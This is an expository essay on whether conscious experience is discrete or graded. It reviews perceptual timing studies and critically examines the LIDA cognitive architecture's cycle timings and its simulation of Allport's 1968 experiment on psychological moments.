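# Is consciousness discrete or graded? What cognitive architectures predict and how the question can be tested

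## Three different questions about discreteness and degree

Conscious experience, such as the look of a page or the sting of a cut, is what a person has while awake or dreaming and lacks in a coma. Psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about whether it is discrete or graded. Their disagreement is hard to follow because they use those two words for several separate claims.

Suppose an experimenter flashes the word "river" on a screen, in faint grey letters, for a few hundredths of a second. The viewer thinks she saw something and can perhaps name the word. The first question is whether her experience continues without interruption while she watches or occurs in separate episodes (temporal discreteness). The second is whether the word enters her consciousness all at once or by degrees. The third is whether there is always a definite answer to whether she is conscious at all.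 If she were coming round from an anaesthetic, there might be a stage at which it was neither definitely true nor definitely false that she was conscious, which philosophers call borderline consciousness.

An answer about the timing does not fix an answer about the word. All four combinations make sense:

| | Experience occurs in separate episodes | Experience runs on unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| **The word enters all at once** | One episode lacks the word and the next contains it in full | The stream never stops, and the word switches on abruptly within it |
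| **The word enters by degrees** | Each episode has its own start and end, and the word can be faint in one and vivid in another | The word fades in smoothly, like a lamp on a dimmer |

The question about the viewer is separate from everything in the table. In *Consciousness science*, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025) distinguish the level of consciousness, which belongs to a whole creature, from the contents of consciousness, such as the sight of a word. Researchers still dispute whether levels are degrees of one thing or positions on several dimensions. Either way, a wide-awake viewer with a very dim impression of "river" is not a borderline case of consciousness, because she definitely has an experience, even though it is weak.

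### Experience, access and the workspace

The question about the word could concern either of two kinds of consciousness. Since a 1995 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, many writers have distinguished phenomenal consciousness (what it feels like to be in a state) from access consciousness (the availability of a content for report, reasoning and the control of action). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Neuroscience of Consciousness* (2018) points out that a content can be available without being used. A viewer who could name the word has access to it even if nobody asks her to.

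All-or-none access is the claim that a content is either fully available to consciousness or not available at all. Graded experience is the claim that a person can experience a content more or less clearly or strongly. Both could be true, though people often argue as if they were rivals. The viewer might be either able or unable to name "river", with nothing in between, while the letters look dim on some of the trials where she can name it and sharp on others. A sudden jump in naming would then not be evidence against degrees in how the word looks.

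Several theories in this dispute propose a mechanism. A cognitive architecture is a specification of the fixed modules and processes of a mind, detailed enough to run, at least in part, as a program. The global workspace is a proposed component of such a mind, a limited-capacity store that sends its selected content to many specialised processes at once. This sending is called broadcast. The idea grew out of "blackboard" programs in computer science, in which specialised units share information through a common store. Roughly, the flashed word competes with whatever else the viewer is taking in. If it wins, the processes for speech, memory and evaluation all receive it, and according to the theory this wide availability makes it conscious. Cleeremans and colleagues class the workspace account as mainly a theory of access, so conclusions drawn from it about felt experience call for caution.

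The claim that experience stops and starts comes from LIDA (Learning Intelligent Distribution Agent), an architecture based on workspace theory, not from the basic idea of a workspace. *The Timing of the Cognitive Cycle* (Madl, Baars and Franklin, 2011) describes LIDA as repeating a cycle of perception, understanding and action selection, with a single conscious content in each cycle.

### Resolution, window, rhythm and gap

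Most of the evidence for separate episodes consists of timing measurements. Four different things appear in these measurements, and writers on the subject often confuse them.

Temporal resolution is the smallest interval at which a person can tell two events apart, and it depends on the sense and the task. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) gives 1–3 milliseconds for two clicks, about 10 for two taps on the skin and about 25 for two flashes. Judging which of two events came first takes a separation of 20–50 milliseconds. Such a limit need not be the length of a moment of experience. A sluggish visual system could make two flashes look simultaneous while running continuously, just as a lens can blur neighbouring points together without dividing the scene into tiles. Herzog and colleagues believe that perception is discrete, but they also treat the resolution of vision and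 the duration of a percept as independent. Durgin (2002), in *The Time Of Consciousness And Vice Versa*, had already suggested that consciousness may be far coarser in time than the mechanisms that make people sensitive to small time differences.

The brain can also register differences in timing that viewers cannot judge. *What Happens in a Moment* (Elliott and Giersch, 2016) describes experiments in which two stimuli appeared on the left and right of a screen and viewers pressed one key for "simultaneous" and another for "asynchronous". At lags under 20 milliseconds, viewers answered "simultaneous" as often as they did for stimuli that really did appear together. Yet at a lag of 17 milliseconds their key presses were still biased towards the side of the later stimulus, so some process had kept the order that they could not report.

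An integration window is the stretch of time within which the brain combines separate stimuli into one percept. If the letters of "river" appeared at different moments, a viewer could still read the word as long as they all appeared within about 80 milliseconds. The psychologist Peter White gives that figure in a letter to *Inference* (2022), along with windows of 240 milliseconds for flashes that mark the corners of a square and up to 500 milliseconds for letters whose dots are split between two displays. White concludes from this spread that there is no common frame, only many processes that finish at different times and produce their results piecemeal.

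A window can slide continuously. A running average of the last day's temperatures, for example, combines twenty-four hours of readings but still changes smoothly from minute to minute. *Building perception block by block*, a reply to defenders of continuous perception, raises an objection to this picture. Two discs flashed one after the other at different places look like one moving disc. A window sliding over the sequence would contain the first disc alone, then both, then the second alone, so the viewer should see a still disc, then movement, then another still disc, but she sees only the movement. This rules out a sliding window that passes its whole content into experience at every instant, but not a continuous process that withholds its output until it has settled on an interpretation.

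*Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi et al., 2019) provides firmer evidence for edges. Small offsets in a stream of moving lines merged over as much as 450 milliseconds, whether or not viewers tried to keep them apart. Offsets that fell into different windows seemed not to merge, even when they were close together in space and time, which suggests some kind of boundary between windows. This boundary is not an interval without experience, because the next window opens once the last one has closed.

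The third candidate is rhythmic variation in sensitivity. Whether a person perceives the faint word may depend on exactly when it arrives. VanRullen (2016), in *Perceptual Cycles*, pooled ten datasets from his laboratory, in which scalp electrodes recorded brain rhythms while volunteers did various visual tasks. What people perceived was related to the phase of the rhythm just before the stimulus, that is, the point it had reached in its cycle. The effect was clearest at about 7 and 11 cycles per second, but it was modest. Across the studies he reviewed, phase accounted for some 10–20% of the variation from trial to trial.

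Commenting on this figure in the letter to Inference, White says that the supposed camera shutter never closes and only lets through about 20% less. That conversion is inexact, because the share of variation that phase explains is not the share of the signal that it blocks. VanRullen also warns that noisy recordings could hide a larger effect. But the shutter would close only if the effect were total, and these data show nothing close to a total effect.

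VanRullen, however, calls the difference between rhythmic and discrete perception a matter of degree. He argues that if a rhythm raises and lowers the threshold for perceiving a stimulus, a weak stimulus will be perceived at some phases and missed at others. A strong stimulus will always be perceived, but sooner at some phases than at others. Two strong flashes a fixed interval apart will therefore seem closer together at some phases than at others, as they would if perception worked in frames. This is a plausible account of perceived timing, but it makes such timing effects weaker evidence for separate episodes, because the system it describes runs continuously.

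The third possibility is a true gap, an interval between two episodes in which there is no experience at all. LIDA's designers are committed to such gaps. Madl and colleagues quote an earlier statement by Stan Franklin's group that conscious episodes are "separated by quite short periods of no conscious content". If that is right, the viewer's experience stops and restarts several times a second while unconscious processing continues, and she doesn't notice. She need not miss any events either, because, as VanRullen points out, an event that arrives too late for one snapshot could wait for the next.

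Only a gap of this kind gives temporal discreteness in the strict sense, since an unbroken stream could still have coarse resolution, long integration windows and rhythmic sensitivity. Many vision scientists use "discrete" more loosely. White defines a frame as a body of perceptual information that begins as a whole, persists unchanged and then gives way to the next. If such frames followed one another without a break, the content of experience would jump, but there would be no moment without experience. Herzog and colleagues compare a percept to the display of a digital watch, which shows 23:07 until it shows 23:08. They add that a percept might instead last only an instant, with nothing after it until the next one. In their view, experiments cannot decide between these two possibilities, because people can report only a percept's features, including how long the stimulus seemed to last.

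One well-known prediction has the same problem. In *Is Consciousness a “Stream”?* (The Brains Blog, 2015), the philosopher Evan Thompson explains that if perception consists of frames with gaps between them, two events a fixed interval apart should look simultaneous when they fall within one frame and successive when they fall in two. But frames without gaps yield the same prediction, so a positive result would not test the strict claim.

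### From the stream of thought to perceptual frames

William James drew the relevant distinction in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He allowed for only two kinds of breach within a single mind: time-gaps, in which consciousness goes out, and breaks in content so abrupt that what follows has no connection with what went before. He described consciousness as a stream partly to deny such breaks in content. He argued that we hear even a thunderclap as breaking in on the silence, so the silence is still present in the experience of the thunder. He was much more guarded about time-gaps. He thought there might be more of them than people suppose, and that they could pass unfelt, with the edges of experience meeting across them much as the visual field closes over the eye's blind spot. He claimed that thought is "sensibly continuous", meaning that it feels continuous, so the discovery of tiny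 unfelt gaps would not refute him.

The opposing view is far older. Herzog and colleagues trace it to the Abhidharma school of Buddhism in the third century BC. Anyone who holds it has to explain what holds a mind together from one moment to the next if consciousness keeps lapsing. According to Srinivasan's *Consciousness Without Content* (2020), the Theravada school proposed a passive form of consciousness that exists only in the gaps between active moments.

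The best-known early version of the discrete view in modern science is John Stroud's. In papers of 1949 and 1956, he proposed that visual experience comes in "psychological moments" of about a tenth of a second (White 2018, *Is conscious perception a series of discrete temporal frames?*). Neuroscientists then largely left the idea alone until 2003, when VanRullen and Christof Koch tentatively concluded that hard evidence was lacking but that discrete perception could not be ruled out. Many studies of brain rhythms followed, and a 2021 review, *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition*, describes discrete perception as a leading view again. The idea also appears outside vision research. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010), Giulio Tononi and Koch hold that the apparent stream of consciousness is really a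 succession of snapshots, each covering about a hundred milliseconds. They base this view on integrated information theory, which explains consciousness by how far a system's parts form a unified whole.

White was less convinced in 2018. He did not think anyone had refuted the hypothesis of frames, but he found no frame duration that the evidence consistently supported, and he warned that periodic brain activity need not mean periodic perception. He and VanRullen nearly agreed on one point, because by 2016 VanRullen had given up the idea of a single sampling rhythm for all of experience and proposed several, running at different speeds in different brain networks.

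## How the LIDA architecture produces separate conscious episodes

LIDA's designers believe that there are true gaps between conscious episodes. The architecture grew out of IDA (Intelligent Distribution Agent), which Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built in the late 1990s to negotiate sailors' new posts by email, work that some 300 staff did for the US Navy. The group designed IDA around the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In *The Role of Consciousness in Memory* (2005), Franklin used the design as a source of hypotheses about people, including the hypothesis that there are gaps between conscious episodes. LIDA added several kinds of learning to IDA and kept the hypothesis. Because the hypothesis came from the structure of a working program, it matters how much of the hypothesis that structure requires.

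### From a flashed word to a key press

Suppose the viewer has to press a key as soon as she sees the faint word "river". The flashed word first leaves a trace in sensory memory, which holds raw input for tens of milliseconds. Small programs called feature detectors each respond to one property of this trace, such as a vertical stroke, and pass activation to perceptual associative memory, a network of nodes for everything the viewer can recognise. Activation is a number attached to an item, and it rises with the item's relevance to the present situation and its past usefulness. It spreads along the links between nodes, and if the activation of the "river" node passes a threshold, a copy of the node enters the workspace.

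This workspace is a preconscious store, larger than the global workspace and separate from it. Its contents decay within tens of seconds, and the viewer is not yet conscious of them. Here the word cues long-term memory, which may supply the memory of a walk along a particular river, and programs called structure-building codelets link the pieces together.

Attention codelets scan the workspace, each for one kind of content, such as something sudden or something relevant to the task. A codelet that finds its content bundles it with related material into a coalition and gives the coalition an activation. According to *A LIDA Cognitive Model Tutorial* (Franklin, Madl and colleagues, 2016), the activation depends on how active the material is, how well it matches the content the codelet looks for and how successful the codelet has been. It also depends on recent history, because a very strong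 winning coalition leaves all the attention codelets less responsive for a while.

The coalitions compete in the global workspace, and the one with the highest activation wins. LIDA broadcasts the winner's content to nearly every module, and the designers count only this content as conscious. The contents of losing coalitions stay in the preconscious store, where they can compete again until they decay. The memory systems learn from the broadcast, and procedural memory, which stores what to do in which circumstances, responds with suitable actions. Action selection picks one of them, here the key press, and the motor system carries it out.

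Entry to the broadcast is all-or-none, because "river" either belongs to the winning coalition or does not. Once in the broadcast, content still varies in activation, and more active content gives more activation to the actions it calls up. LIDA's designers make no claim about felt experience, and the model does not link this activation to how clear the word looks.

### Where the timings come from

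Madl and colleagues estimate that perception takes 80–100 milliseconds and that the broadcast begins 200–280 milliseconds after the stimulus, a period that includes perception. Action selection takes an estimated 60–110 milliseconds more, so the whole cycle lasts 260–390 milliseconds. They call these working estimates and restrict them to simple tasks that make little use of memory.

The figure for perception has the best support. Liu and colleagues recorded from electrodes inside the brains of epilepsy patients and could tell what category of object a patient was looking at from activity 100 milliseconds after the object appeared. In other experiments, magnetic pulses to the visual areas impaired sight most when they came 80–100 milliseconds after the stimulus, and later pulses had little or no effect.

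To estimate when the broadcast occurs, Madl and colleagues relied mainly on studies that compare brain activity when people do and do not see the same thing. Gaillard and colleagues showed patients words, sometimes masking them with a second image so that the patients did not see them. From recordings inside the brain, they estimated that conscious processing occurs 200–300 milliseconds after a word appears. Scalp recordings from similar experiments gave 270 milliseconds, and magnetic recordings of people trying to detect a faint grating gave 240. Madl and colleagues used only the earliest time from each experiment because later activity might reflect choosing a response.

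Madl and colleagues also regard the attentional blink as consistent with one conscious content per cycle. People who have just identified one target in a rapid stream of images often miss a second, most often when it appears about 225 milliseconds after the first. But people usually report both targets when the second directly follows the first, 100 milliseconds later. This fits LIDA only if one broadcast can hold both targets or broadcasts can follow each other that fast. When the group later simulated the blink, they also had to assume a limited attentional resource that takes about 400 milliseconds to recharge. The blink is therefore weak evidence for the length of a cycle.

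The estimate for action selection is even less certain because it is calculated by subtraction. Bauer and colleagues, for example, found that people responded to a stimulus after 279 milliseconds on average, and that strong high-frequency brain activity began at about 200 milliseconds. Subtracting the second figure from the first, and another 20 milliseconds for the command to travel from brain to hand, leaves about 60 milliseconds for choosing the action. This calculation assumes that the choice starts when the earlier process shows up in the recording, but Madl and colleagues themselves cite evidence that the brain prepares several actions in parallel while it is still collecting the information to choose between them.

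Nearly all of this evidence concerns when conscious processing begins. A claim about gaps also needs to know when it stops.

### The reaction-time agent

Madl and colleagues put their timings into a small program that presses a button when a light turns green. Its average time over 30 trials was 283 milliseconds. To estimate the cycle in people, they took reaction times of 190–220 milliseconds and subtracted 20 milliseconds for the signal to reach the hand. This gave roughly 170–200 milliseconds, and they used 200 for the comparison.

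The program's main settings were these:

| What the setting controls | Interval | Where the value came from |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent samples its surroundings | 20 ms | Specific to this task |
| How often the feature detectors run | 30 ms | First responses in the human visual cortex |
| How often the attention codelets run | 200 ms | Estimated start of conscious processing in people |
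| Longest wait before an automatic broadcast | 200 ms | The same estimate |
| How often the agent retrieves and selects an action | 110 ms | Upper estimate for action selection in people |

Madl and colleagues chose these values to produce a broadcast at 200–280 milliseconds, and they say that the agreement does not prove the cycle or its timings. Their long-term aim is to find a single set of values that reproduces many different experiments without further adjustment, which would be a much harder test.

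People respond about 80 milliseconds faster than the agent, which Madl and colleagues attribute mainly to expectation, because a person waiting for the light prepares the movement in advance. But the human figures are hard to reconcile with their own estimates. If a person's whole cycle takes 170–200 milliseconds and action selection takes 60–110 of them, the broadcast has to begin 60–140 milliseconds after the light changes, well before the supposed minimum of 200. Even if preparation reduced action selection time to zero, the broadcast would barely come in time. It is more likely that people respond this fast without waiting for a broadcast. LIDA allows for this in what its designers call an alarm, as when a driver is already braking by the time she becomes conscious of the car that swerved in front of her. If simple key presses work in a similar way, their speed cannot be used to measure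 a cycle that includes a conscious episode.

The agent also leaves most of the theory untested. It has only one coalition at a time, so nothing competes with the green light for consciousness. And its score would be the same whether the light stayed in consciousness until the next broadcast or left it immediately.

Ukov, Tsochev and Yoshinov have since tried to time the cycle in a different way. *A Monitoring System for Measuring the Cognitive Cycle* (2025) describes their exploratory system, which uses a continuous reaction-time task. They work from their own theory, which treats attention as an action inside the mind.

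### A pair of rhythms to carry the episodes

Madl and colleagues propose that conscious episodes start and stop through theta-gamma coupling, in which bursts of gamma activity (30–150 cycles per second) occur at a particular point in each theta cycle (4–7 per second). Cells that respond to different features of one object fire in step at gamma rates. On this account, the theta rhythm assembles such groups of cells across distant parts of the brain, and each assembly carries one conscious content. The episode ends when the assembly breaks up, a process called phase scattering. A theta cycle lasts about 140–250 milliseconds, so a cognitive cycle must last at least that long.

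The most direct evidence comes from binocular rivalry, in which each eye receives a different picture and the viewer's perception alternates between them. Doesburg and colleagues found that networks of gamma activity formed and dissolved at theta rates, in time with these switches. This links the networks to changes in what people see. But phase scattering could be a lapse in consciousness or only the change from one picture to the next, and the timing of the switches is consistent with both.

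The tutorial makes the proposal harder to test. In it, Franklin and colleagues use "theta-gamma" for almost any pairing of a slow brain wave with a fast one, and suggest the slow wave might equally be in the delta range, below theta, or the alpha range, above it. They also treat every coalition as a theta-gamma pairing, including those that lose. The winner differs only in that its activity spreads across the cortex, so detecting the coupling is not enough to identify a conscious episode.

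### What keeps the broadcasts apart

LIDA has no central clock. Its modules run all the time, each at its own pace. A cognitive cycle is the path that a piece of information takes through them, and one cycle starts before the last has finished. While the viewer's motor system is preparing the key press, her sensory memory is already taking in whatever replaced the word.

This independence has two exceptions: action selection chooses one behaviour at a time, and broadcasts occur one after another. In Franklin's 2005 paper, cycles may overlap only if consciousness stays serial. Overlap also allows more frequent broadcasts, because cycles of 260–390 milliseconds run end to end would produce only about three or four a second, whereas Franklin's group proposes five to ten.

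Something must also determine when each broadcast happens. The competition cannot run continuously, as Franklin and colleagues point out, and they have experimented with four triggers, any of which can start it:

- One coalition's activation passes a threshold.
- The combined activation of all the coalitions passes a collective threshold.
- No new coalition has arrived for a set time.
- No broadcast has occurred for a set time.

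The thresholds let a loud noise or an urgent thought be broadcast quickly. The last trigger is the default, and it keeps broadcasts coming when little is happening, as in meditation, when the winning content may be trivial.

These rules make LIDA's episodes separate but irregular. A sudden bang can trigger the next broadcast early, while the timeout sets the rate when little is happening. White's finding that no single frame duration fits the evidence is therefore less of a problem for LIDA than for a theory with a fixed frame rate. However, LIDA's prediction is also vaguer, since a wide range of intervals would be compatible with the model.

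### From separate broadcasts to empty intervals

Franklin argues that cycles must preserve the seriality of consciousness and that conscious events are "therefore" discrete episodes with short periods of no content between them. If being conscious of something consists in its being the content of a broadcast, and broadcasts are separate events with one winner each, then conscious contents do arrive in separate events. But the empty periods don't follow, because contents can come one after another without a gap.

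The "one content" broadcast at a time is a coalition, which can contain several structures. Baars (2013) suggests that a conscious moment holds between one and four unrelated items, so one broadcast could carry the word, an itch and the sound of a door.

LIDA predicts empty periods between conscious episodes only if its designers also assume that a content stops being conscious before the next broadcast begins. Madl and colleagues state that the agent becomes aware of an object at the moment the object becomes part of the broadcast. They appeal to phase scattering in the brain to explain how awareness ends, but the agent's main timing settings do not include a duration for a broadcast.

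Whether gaps separate LIDA's conscious episodes depends on how long each broadcast lasts and how often broadcasts occur. Baars thinks that a broadcast lasts roughly 100–200 milliseconds. At ten broadcasts a second, broadcasts of 100 milliseconds leave no gap. At five a second, broadcasts of 100 milliseconds leave the viewer without conscious content half the time, while broadcasts of 200 milliseconds leave no gap. All of these values fall within the ranges that Baars and Franklin's group propose, so the model is compatible with long gaps and with none.

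Franklin also describes the broadcast as necessary for conscious experience. This could mean that an experience lasts only while a broadcast is in progress, so any pause between broadcasts is unconscious. It could equally mean that a broadcast is necessary to start an experience, which then lasts until another replaces it. The designers seem to intend the stricter meaning, since Madl and colleagues justify the timeout as a way to avoid an extended unconscious period. But this is a view about what broadcasts do for consciousness, and the program would run identically on either reading.

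One feature of LIDA counts against gaps between conscious episodes. A new broadcast can include contents from earlier broadcasts that have not yet faded. LIDA could reproduce Allport's experiment on perceived simultaneity only with this addition. Madl and colleagues compare it to an old cathode-ray screen, on which each new image contains traces of earlier ones. But phosphor that is still glowing when the next image arrives has also been glowing between the images, so the comparison fits an unbroken experience whose content changes in jumps better than it fits episodes with nothing between them.

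According to the tutorial, LIDA does not address phenomenal consciousness, and Kugele (2023), in *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition*, likens its notion of consciousness to access consciousness. The gaps would therefore have to be gaps in access. But access consciousness is availability, and a content can stay available after its broadcast ends, so a pause in broadcasting need not be a pause in access. LIDA keeps the last few tens of broadcasts in the conscious contents queue for about three seconds, and structure-building codelets can use any of them. If someone asked the viewer during a gap what she had just read, she could still answer "river" after a few more cycles.

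### Similar cycles without conscious moments

Several older architectures have a cycle of about the same length. ACT-R, developed mainly by the psychologist John Anderson, and EPIC, a close relative, simulate how people carry out tasks by applying rules. The Model Human Processor of Card, Moran and Newell is a simpler scheme for calculating how long a task will take. Madl and colleagues compare the timings, in milliseconds:

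| | Perception | Perception and cognition together | Action | Whole cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-R | 85 | 185 | 50 | 235 |
| EPIC | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Model Human Processor | 100 | 170 | 70 | 240 |
| LIDA | 80–100 | 200–280, to the start of the broadcast | 60–110 | 260–390 |

The last column is a rough guide because "action" means the movement itself in ACT-R and EPIC, but only choosing what to do in LIDA.

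The cycle in these other models is similar to LIDA's, but it involves no claim about consciousness. The middle stage in ACT-R and EPIC finds and applies production rules, such as "if the word is the target, press the key". ACT-R applies its rules one at a time, so it has a serial bottleneck much like LIDA's, but it has no principle that identifies one of its steps with being conscious. LIDA takes such a principle from global workspace theory. Without it, LIDA would be another model that senses, thinks and acts about three times a second or faster. Kugele describes LIDA as one of only a few architectures that attempt to model consciousness.

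If someone added a principle of this kind to ACT-R, the result would depend on which component it linked to consciousness. If the viewer were conscious only of the rule being applied, her consciousness would come in pulses. If she were conscious of whatever was in ACT-R's buffers (the small stores that its rules consult), her consciousness could be continuous, because a buffer keeps its content until something changes it. The processing and its timing would be the same in both cases. A serial cycle alone therefore cannot establish that consciousness is discrete in time, in ACT-R or in LIDA.

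### The hypothesis in later LIDA papers

LIDA's designers have kept the serial broadcasts, but their estimate of the cycle's length has grown. In 2005 Franklin put it at 100–200 milliseconds. The 2011 timing paper gives 260–390 milliseconds, the tutorial about 200–500, and Franklin's *The Mind According to LIDA* (2012) 300–600. The tutorial still gives a rate of five to ten action selections a second, so the longer cycles have to overlap more.

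The later papers are less definite about the gaps. The 2012 summary attributes "the illusion of continuity of consciousness" to the serial broadcasts, and Snaider, McCall and Franklin (2009), in *Time production and representation in a conceptual and computational cognitive model*, argued that the mind constructs continuity and the immediate present. This could explain why nobody notices the gaps, but it would explain equally well why nobody notices the joins between frames that follow each other directly. The tutorial defends LIDA's discrete mechanism without repeating that there are intervals with no conscious content, and Kugele's 2023 account describes a winner-take-all competition and a global broadcast within cycles that may overlap. The gaps can fairly be described as a tentative hypothesis, which is how *Conceptual Commitments of the LIDA Model of Cognition* (Franklin, Strain and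 colleagues, 2014) describes the model's basic assumptions. It explains that they were adopted because work on a whole mind cannot wait until each field has settled its disputes.

The most testable addition concerns the sense of duration. According to the tutorial, LIDA can estimate how long an event lasted by counting the broadcasts in the conscious contents queue that contain it. An event of fixed length should then seem longer when broadcasts are more frequent, such as during a scene full of urgent events that keep crossing the threshold. Confirming this prediction would support the idea that the mind counts separate broadcasts, but it would not show whether consciousness lapses between them, because the count would be the same either way.

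## Stroud's discrete moments, Allport's experiment and LIDA's simulation of it

In 1968 the psychologist Alan Allport published an experiment that tested John Stroud's hypothesis of psychological moments. Madl and colleagues accept that the results contradict Stroud, but they argue that a discrete theory can fit them if successive moments can share contents. LIDA's designers therefore explain the results by the carry-over of contents between broadcasts.

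### Two kinds of moment

Stroud assumed that moments do not overlap, so each event belongs to exactly one of them. He also assumed that a moment preserves no order, so a person experiences everything in it as simultaneous. If a moment lasts M milliseconds, one moment contains whatever arrives between 0 and M, the next whatever arrives between M and 2M, and so on. According to White, Stroud allowed M to range from about 50 to about 200 milliseconds rather than fixing it at a tenth of a second.

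The idea developed from a 1947 proposal by Walter Pitts and Warren McCulloch, in which one layer of brain cells sends impulses to a second layer that averages them over a fixed scanning cycle. This averaging destroys any information about timing within the cycle. Stroud concluded that people do not perceive movement within a moment but infer it from the differences between one moment and the next. However, Elliott and Giersch studied key presses that were biased by the order of stimuli even though viewers could not report that order. This suggests that the brain keeps some timing information, so Stroud's assumption that it is lost holds at most for what people consciously experience.

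On the rival hypothesis, the travelling moment, the window slides, so at any time t the person is conscious of whatever arrived between t − M and t. Suppose M is 100 milliseconds and two flashes come 60 milliseconds apart. If Stroud is right, a boundary between moments falls between the flashes on 60% of occasions, and the viewer sees them as successive. On the other 40%, both flashes fall into one moment and look simultaneous. With a travelling moment, the window always contains the first flash alone, then both for 40 milliseconds, then the second alone. *Is perception discrete or continuous?* (VanRullen and Koch, 2003) sets out a test for discrete perception that relies on this contrast, using two events a fixed interval apart.

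Stroud's assumptions are stricter than some of his supporters noticed. White describes how Tim Shallice used them in 1964 to explain Albert Michotte's experiments on perceived causes. Michotte showed people a moving shape that touched a second shape, which then moved off. If the second shape left within 56 milliseconds, the first seemed to launch it. Between 56 and 140 milliseconds, it still seemed to be launched, but late or after sticking to the first shape. After longer delays, people almost never saw a launch. Shallice reasoned that the shapes seem to stick when their contact fills a whole moment, and calculated that a moment lasts about 100 milliseconds. But White objects that if everything in a moment seems to happen at once, contact that fills one moment has no felt duration and cannot look like sticking. Later experimenters also found that people saw launches at much longer delays.

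### A line that steps up the screen

Allport's display showed a single horizontal line that jumped upwards through 12 positions. The screen then stayed blank for as long as the climb had taken, before the cycle repeated. Twelve people controlled the speed. When the line moved slowly, they saw it jump from place to place. As they sped it up, they saw several lines moving together, and eventually a stationary array of 12 lines flickering in unison. In some trials they started slow and shortened the cycle until they saw no movement, and in others they started with the stationary array and lengthened the cycle.

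If the whole cycle lasts T, the climb takes T/2 and the blank takes T/2. On Stroud's theory, a person who starts with a slow display and speeds it up sees movement as long as the climb takes longer than M, because no moment can contain all 12 lines. When T falls to 2M, the climb just fits into one moment and the blank into the next, so full and empty moments alternate and the array flickers without moving. For a person who starts with a fast display and slows it down, every moment at first covers at least a whole cycle and so contains all 12 lines. Movement should appear once T exceeds M, because some moments then miss some of the lines. The cycle length at which movement disappears as the display speeds up should therefore be twice the length at which it appears as the display slows down.

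The travelling moment hypothesis predicts the same threshold whether people increase or decrease the speed. If T is no longer than M, the window always contains all 12 lines. If T is longer, lines keep dropping out of the window and returning in order, which looks like movement.

Madl and colleagues also expect one cycle to be twice as long as the other, with the longer one occurring when people speed the display up. However, they swap the descriptions of the two cases. They say that the complete cycle fits into one moment at the longer setting, and that full and empty moments alternate at the shorter one. But if a complete cycle fits exactly into one moment, halving its length puts two cycles into each moment and leaves no moment empty.

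Allport also ran a full-screen version, with no blank. The 12 positions covered the whole screen, and the line returned to the bottom as soon as it had reached the top. Here even Stroud's moments give a single threshold, because at T = 2M one moment would contain the lower six lines and the next the upper six, and the viewer would see a jump. These are the predictions, the average settings of the 12 people and the settings of the LIDA agent that Madl and colleagues built to simulate them:

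| | Half screen, speeding up | Half screen, slowing down | Full screen, speeding up | Full screen, slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete moments | 2M | M | M | M |
| Travelling moment | M | M | M | M |
| People | 95.5 ms | 81.4 ms | 86.2 ms | 70.7 ms |
| LIDA agent | 96 ms | 96 ms | 84 ms | 84 ms |

In the half-screen version, people's two settings differ by a factor of 1.17 rather than 2. If M were 81.4 milliseconds, people speeding up the display should have stopped at about 163 milliseconds, but they continued to 95.5 milliseconds.

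Madl and colleagues report that the difference between the two directions is not significant, but the averages and standard deviations they list suggest that it is probably real. The difference is about 2.3 times its standard error in the half-screen version and 3.6 times in the full-screen version. However, it is slightly larger in the full-screen version (15.5 milliseconds against 14.1), where Stroud's hypothesis predicts no difference. A more likely explanation is that people stopped a little early in both directions.

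### How badly the result damages Stroud

The factor of two holds only if the moments are in step with the display. White includes Stroud among the writers who believed that the brain divides time independently of outside events. Suppose T is exactly 2M but a moment begins halfway through the climb. That moment contains the upper six lines and the next contains the lower six, so the viewer sees movement. If T differs very slightly from 2M, the moments drift in and out of step with the display, and the array looks still only occasionally.

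According to Madl and colleagues, people had to find the speed at which movement disappeared for good, not just briefly. A careful viewer would therefore have continued past the occasional stillness near 2M to M, where she would also stop when coming from the other direction. Stroud's moments would then produce a single threshold too, so the missing factor of two is weaker evidence against them than Madl and colleagues suppose.

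White also mentions Haber and Hershenson's 1973 proposal that the onset of a stimulus starts a new series of moments. If each climb started a new series, the moments would always be in step with the climbs. The half-screen array would stop moving at 2M in both directions and the full-screen array at M, so the half-screen settings should be twice as long. They were only 11% and 15% longer, which is strong evidence against this version.

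A better way to distinguish Stroud's moments from a travelling one is by the direction of the remaining movement. Take the full-screen display with M at 100 milliseconds and T at 110. Stroud's first moment leaves out the last 10 milliseconds of the cycle, when the line is at the top. The next moment includes those but leaves out the 10 milliseconds before them, when the line was slightly lower. The viewer should see an almost complete array with a dark gap stepping down the screen, although the line is climbing. With a travelling moment, the gap is always just ahead of the line, so it moves up. Madl and colleagues report only the thresholds for people and for their agent, not the direction of any apparent movement.

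### How LIDA gets a single threshold

The LIDA agent has 12 feature detectors, one for each line. The lines reach the broadcast through the usual cycle. Whether a line carries over into later broadcasts depends on how long ago the agent perceived it and how much attention it attracts.

Madl and colleagues do not explain how this produces one threshold, but it follows if all the lines fade at the same rate. Suppose a line can enter a broadcast for P milliseconds after the agent detects it. If the display's cycle is no longer than P, every broadcast contains all 12 lines, whenever it happens. If the cycle is longer, some lines are missing, and the missing lines usually differ from one broadcast to the next. The threshold is therefore P in both directions.

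It is harder to find out what fixes P at roughly 84–96 milliseconds. Madl and colleagues list timing settings only for their reaction-time agent and give no rate of fading for the Allport agent. The reaction-time settings look unsuitable for this task because that agent samples its surroundings only every 20 milliseconds. In a half-screen cycle of 96 milliseconds, each line is visible for 4 milliseconds, so the agent would catch two or three of the 12 lines on each climb.

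The length of the cognitive cycle, 260–390 milliseconds, does not explain the threshold either, because cycles can overlap. The interval between broadcasts matters more, but it is hard to reconcile with the simulation. A line can carry over from one broadcast to the next only if P is longer than that interval, which Franklin's group puts at 100–200 milliseconds. If lines lasted that long, the agent would see a stationary array at display cycles of 100 milliseconds or more, but its thresholds were 96 and 84 milliseconds. For carry-over to explain both results, broadcasts would have to come less than 84 milliseconds apart, or more than about twelve times a second. If they come more slowly, the lines fade before the next broadcast, and something other than carry-over produces the single threshold.

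The agent also matches people less closely than it first appears to. Its settings are within about two milliseconds of theirs when both speed the display up, but 13–15 milliseconds longer than theirs when both slow it down. Since LIDA's software counts time in simulated milliseconds, the line may have to stay at each position for a whole number of them. A half-screen cycle, which has 24 equal steps, would then have to last a multiple of 24 milliseconds, such as 72, 96 or 120, so a match to within half a millisecond of the human average would be partly luck.

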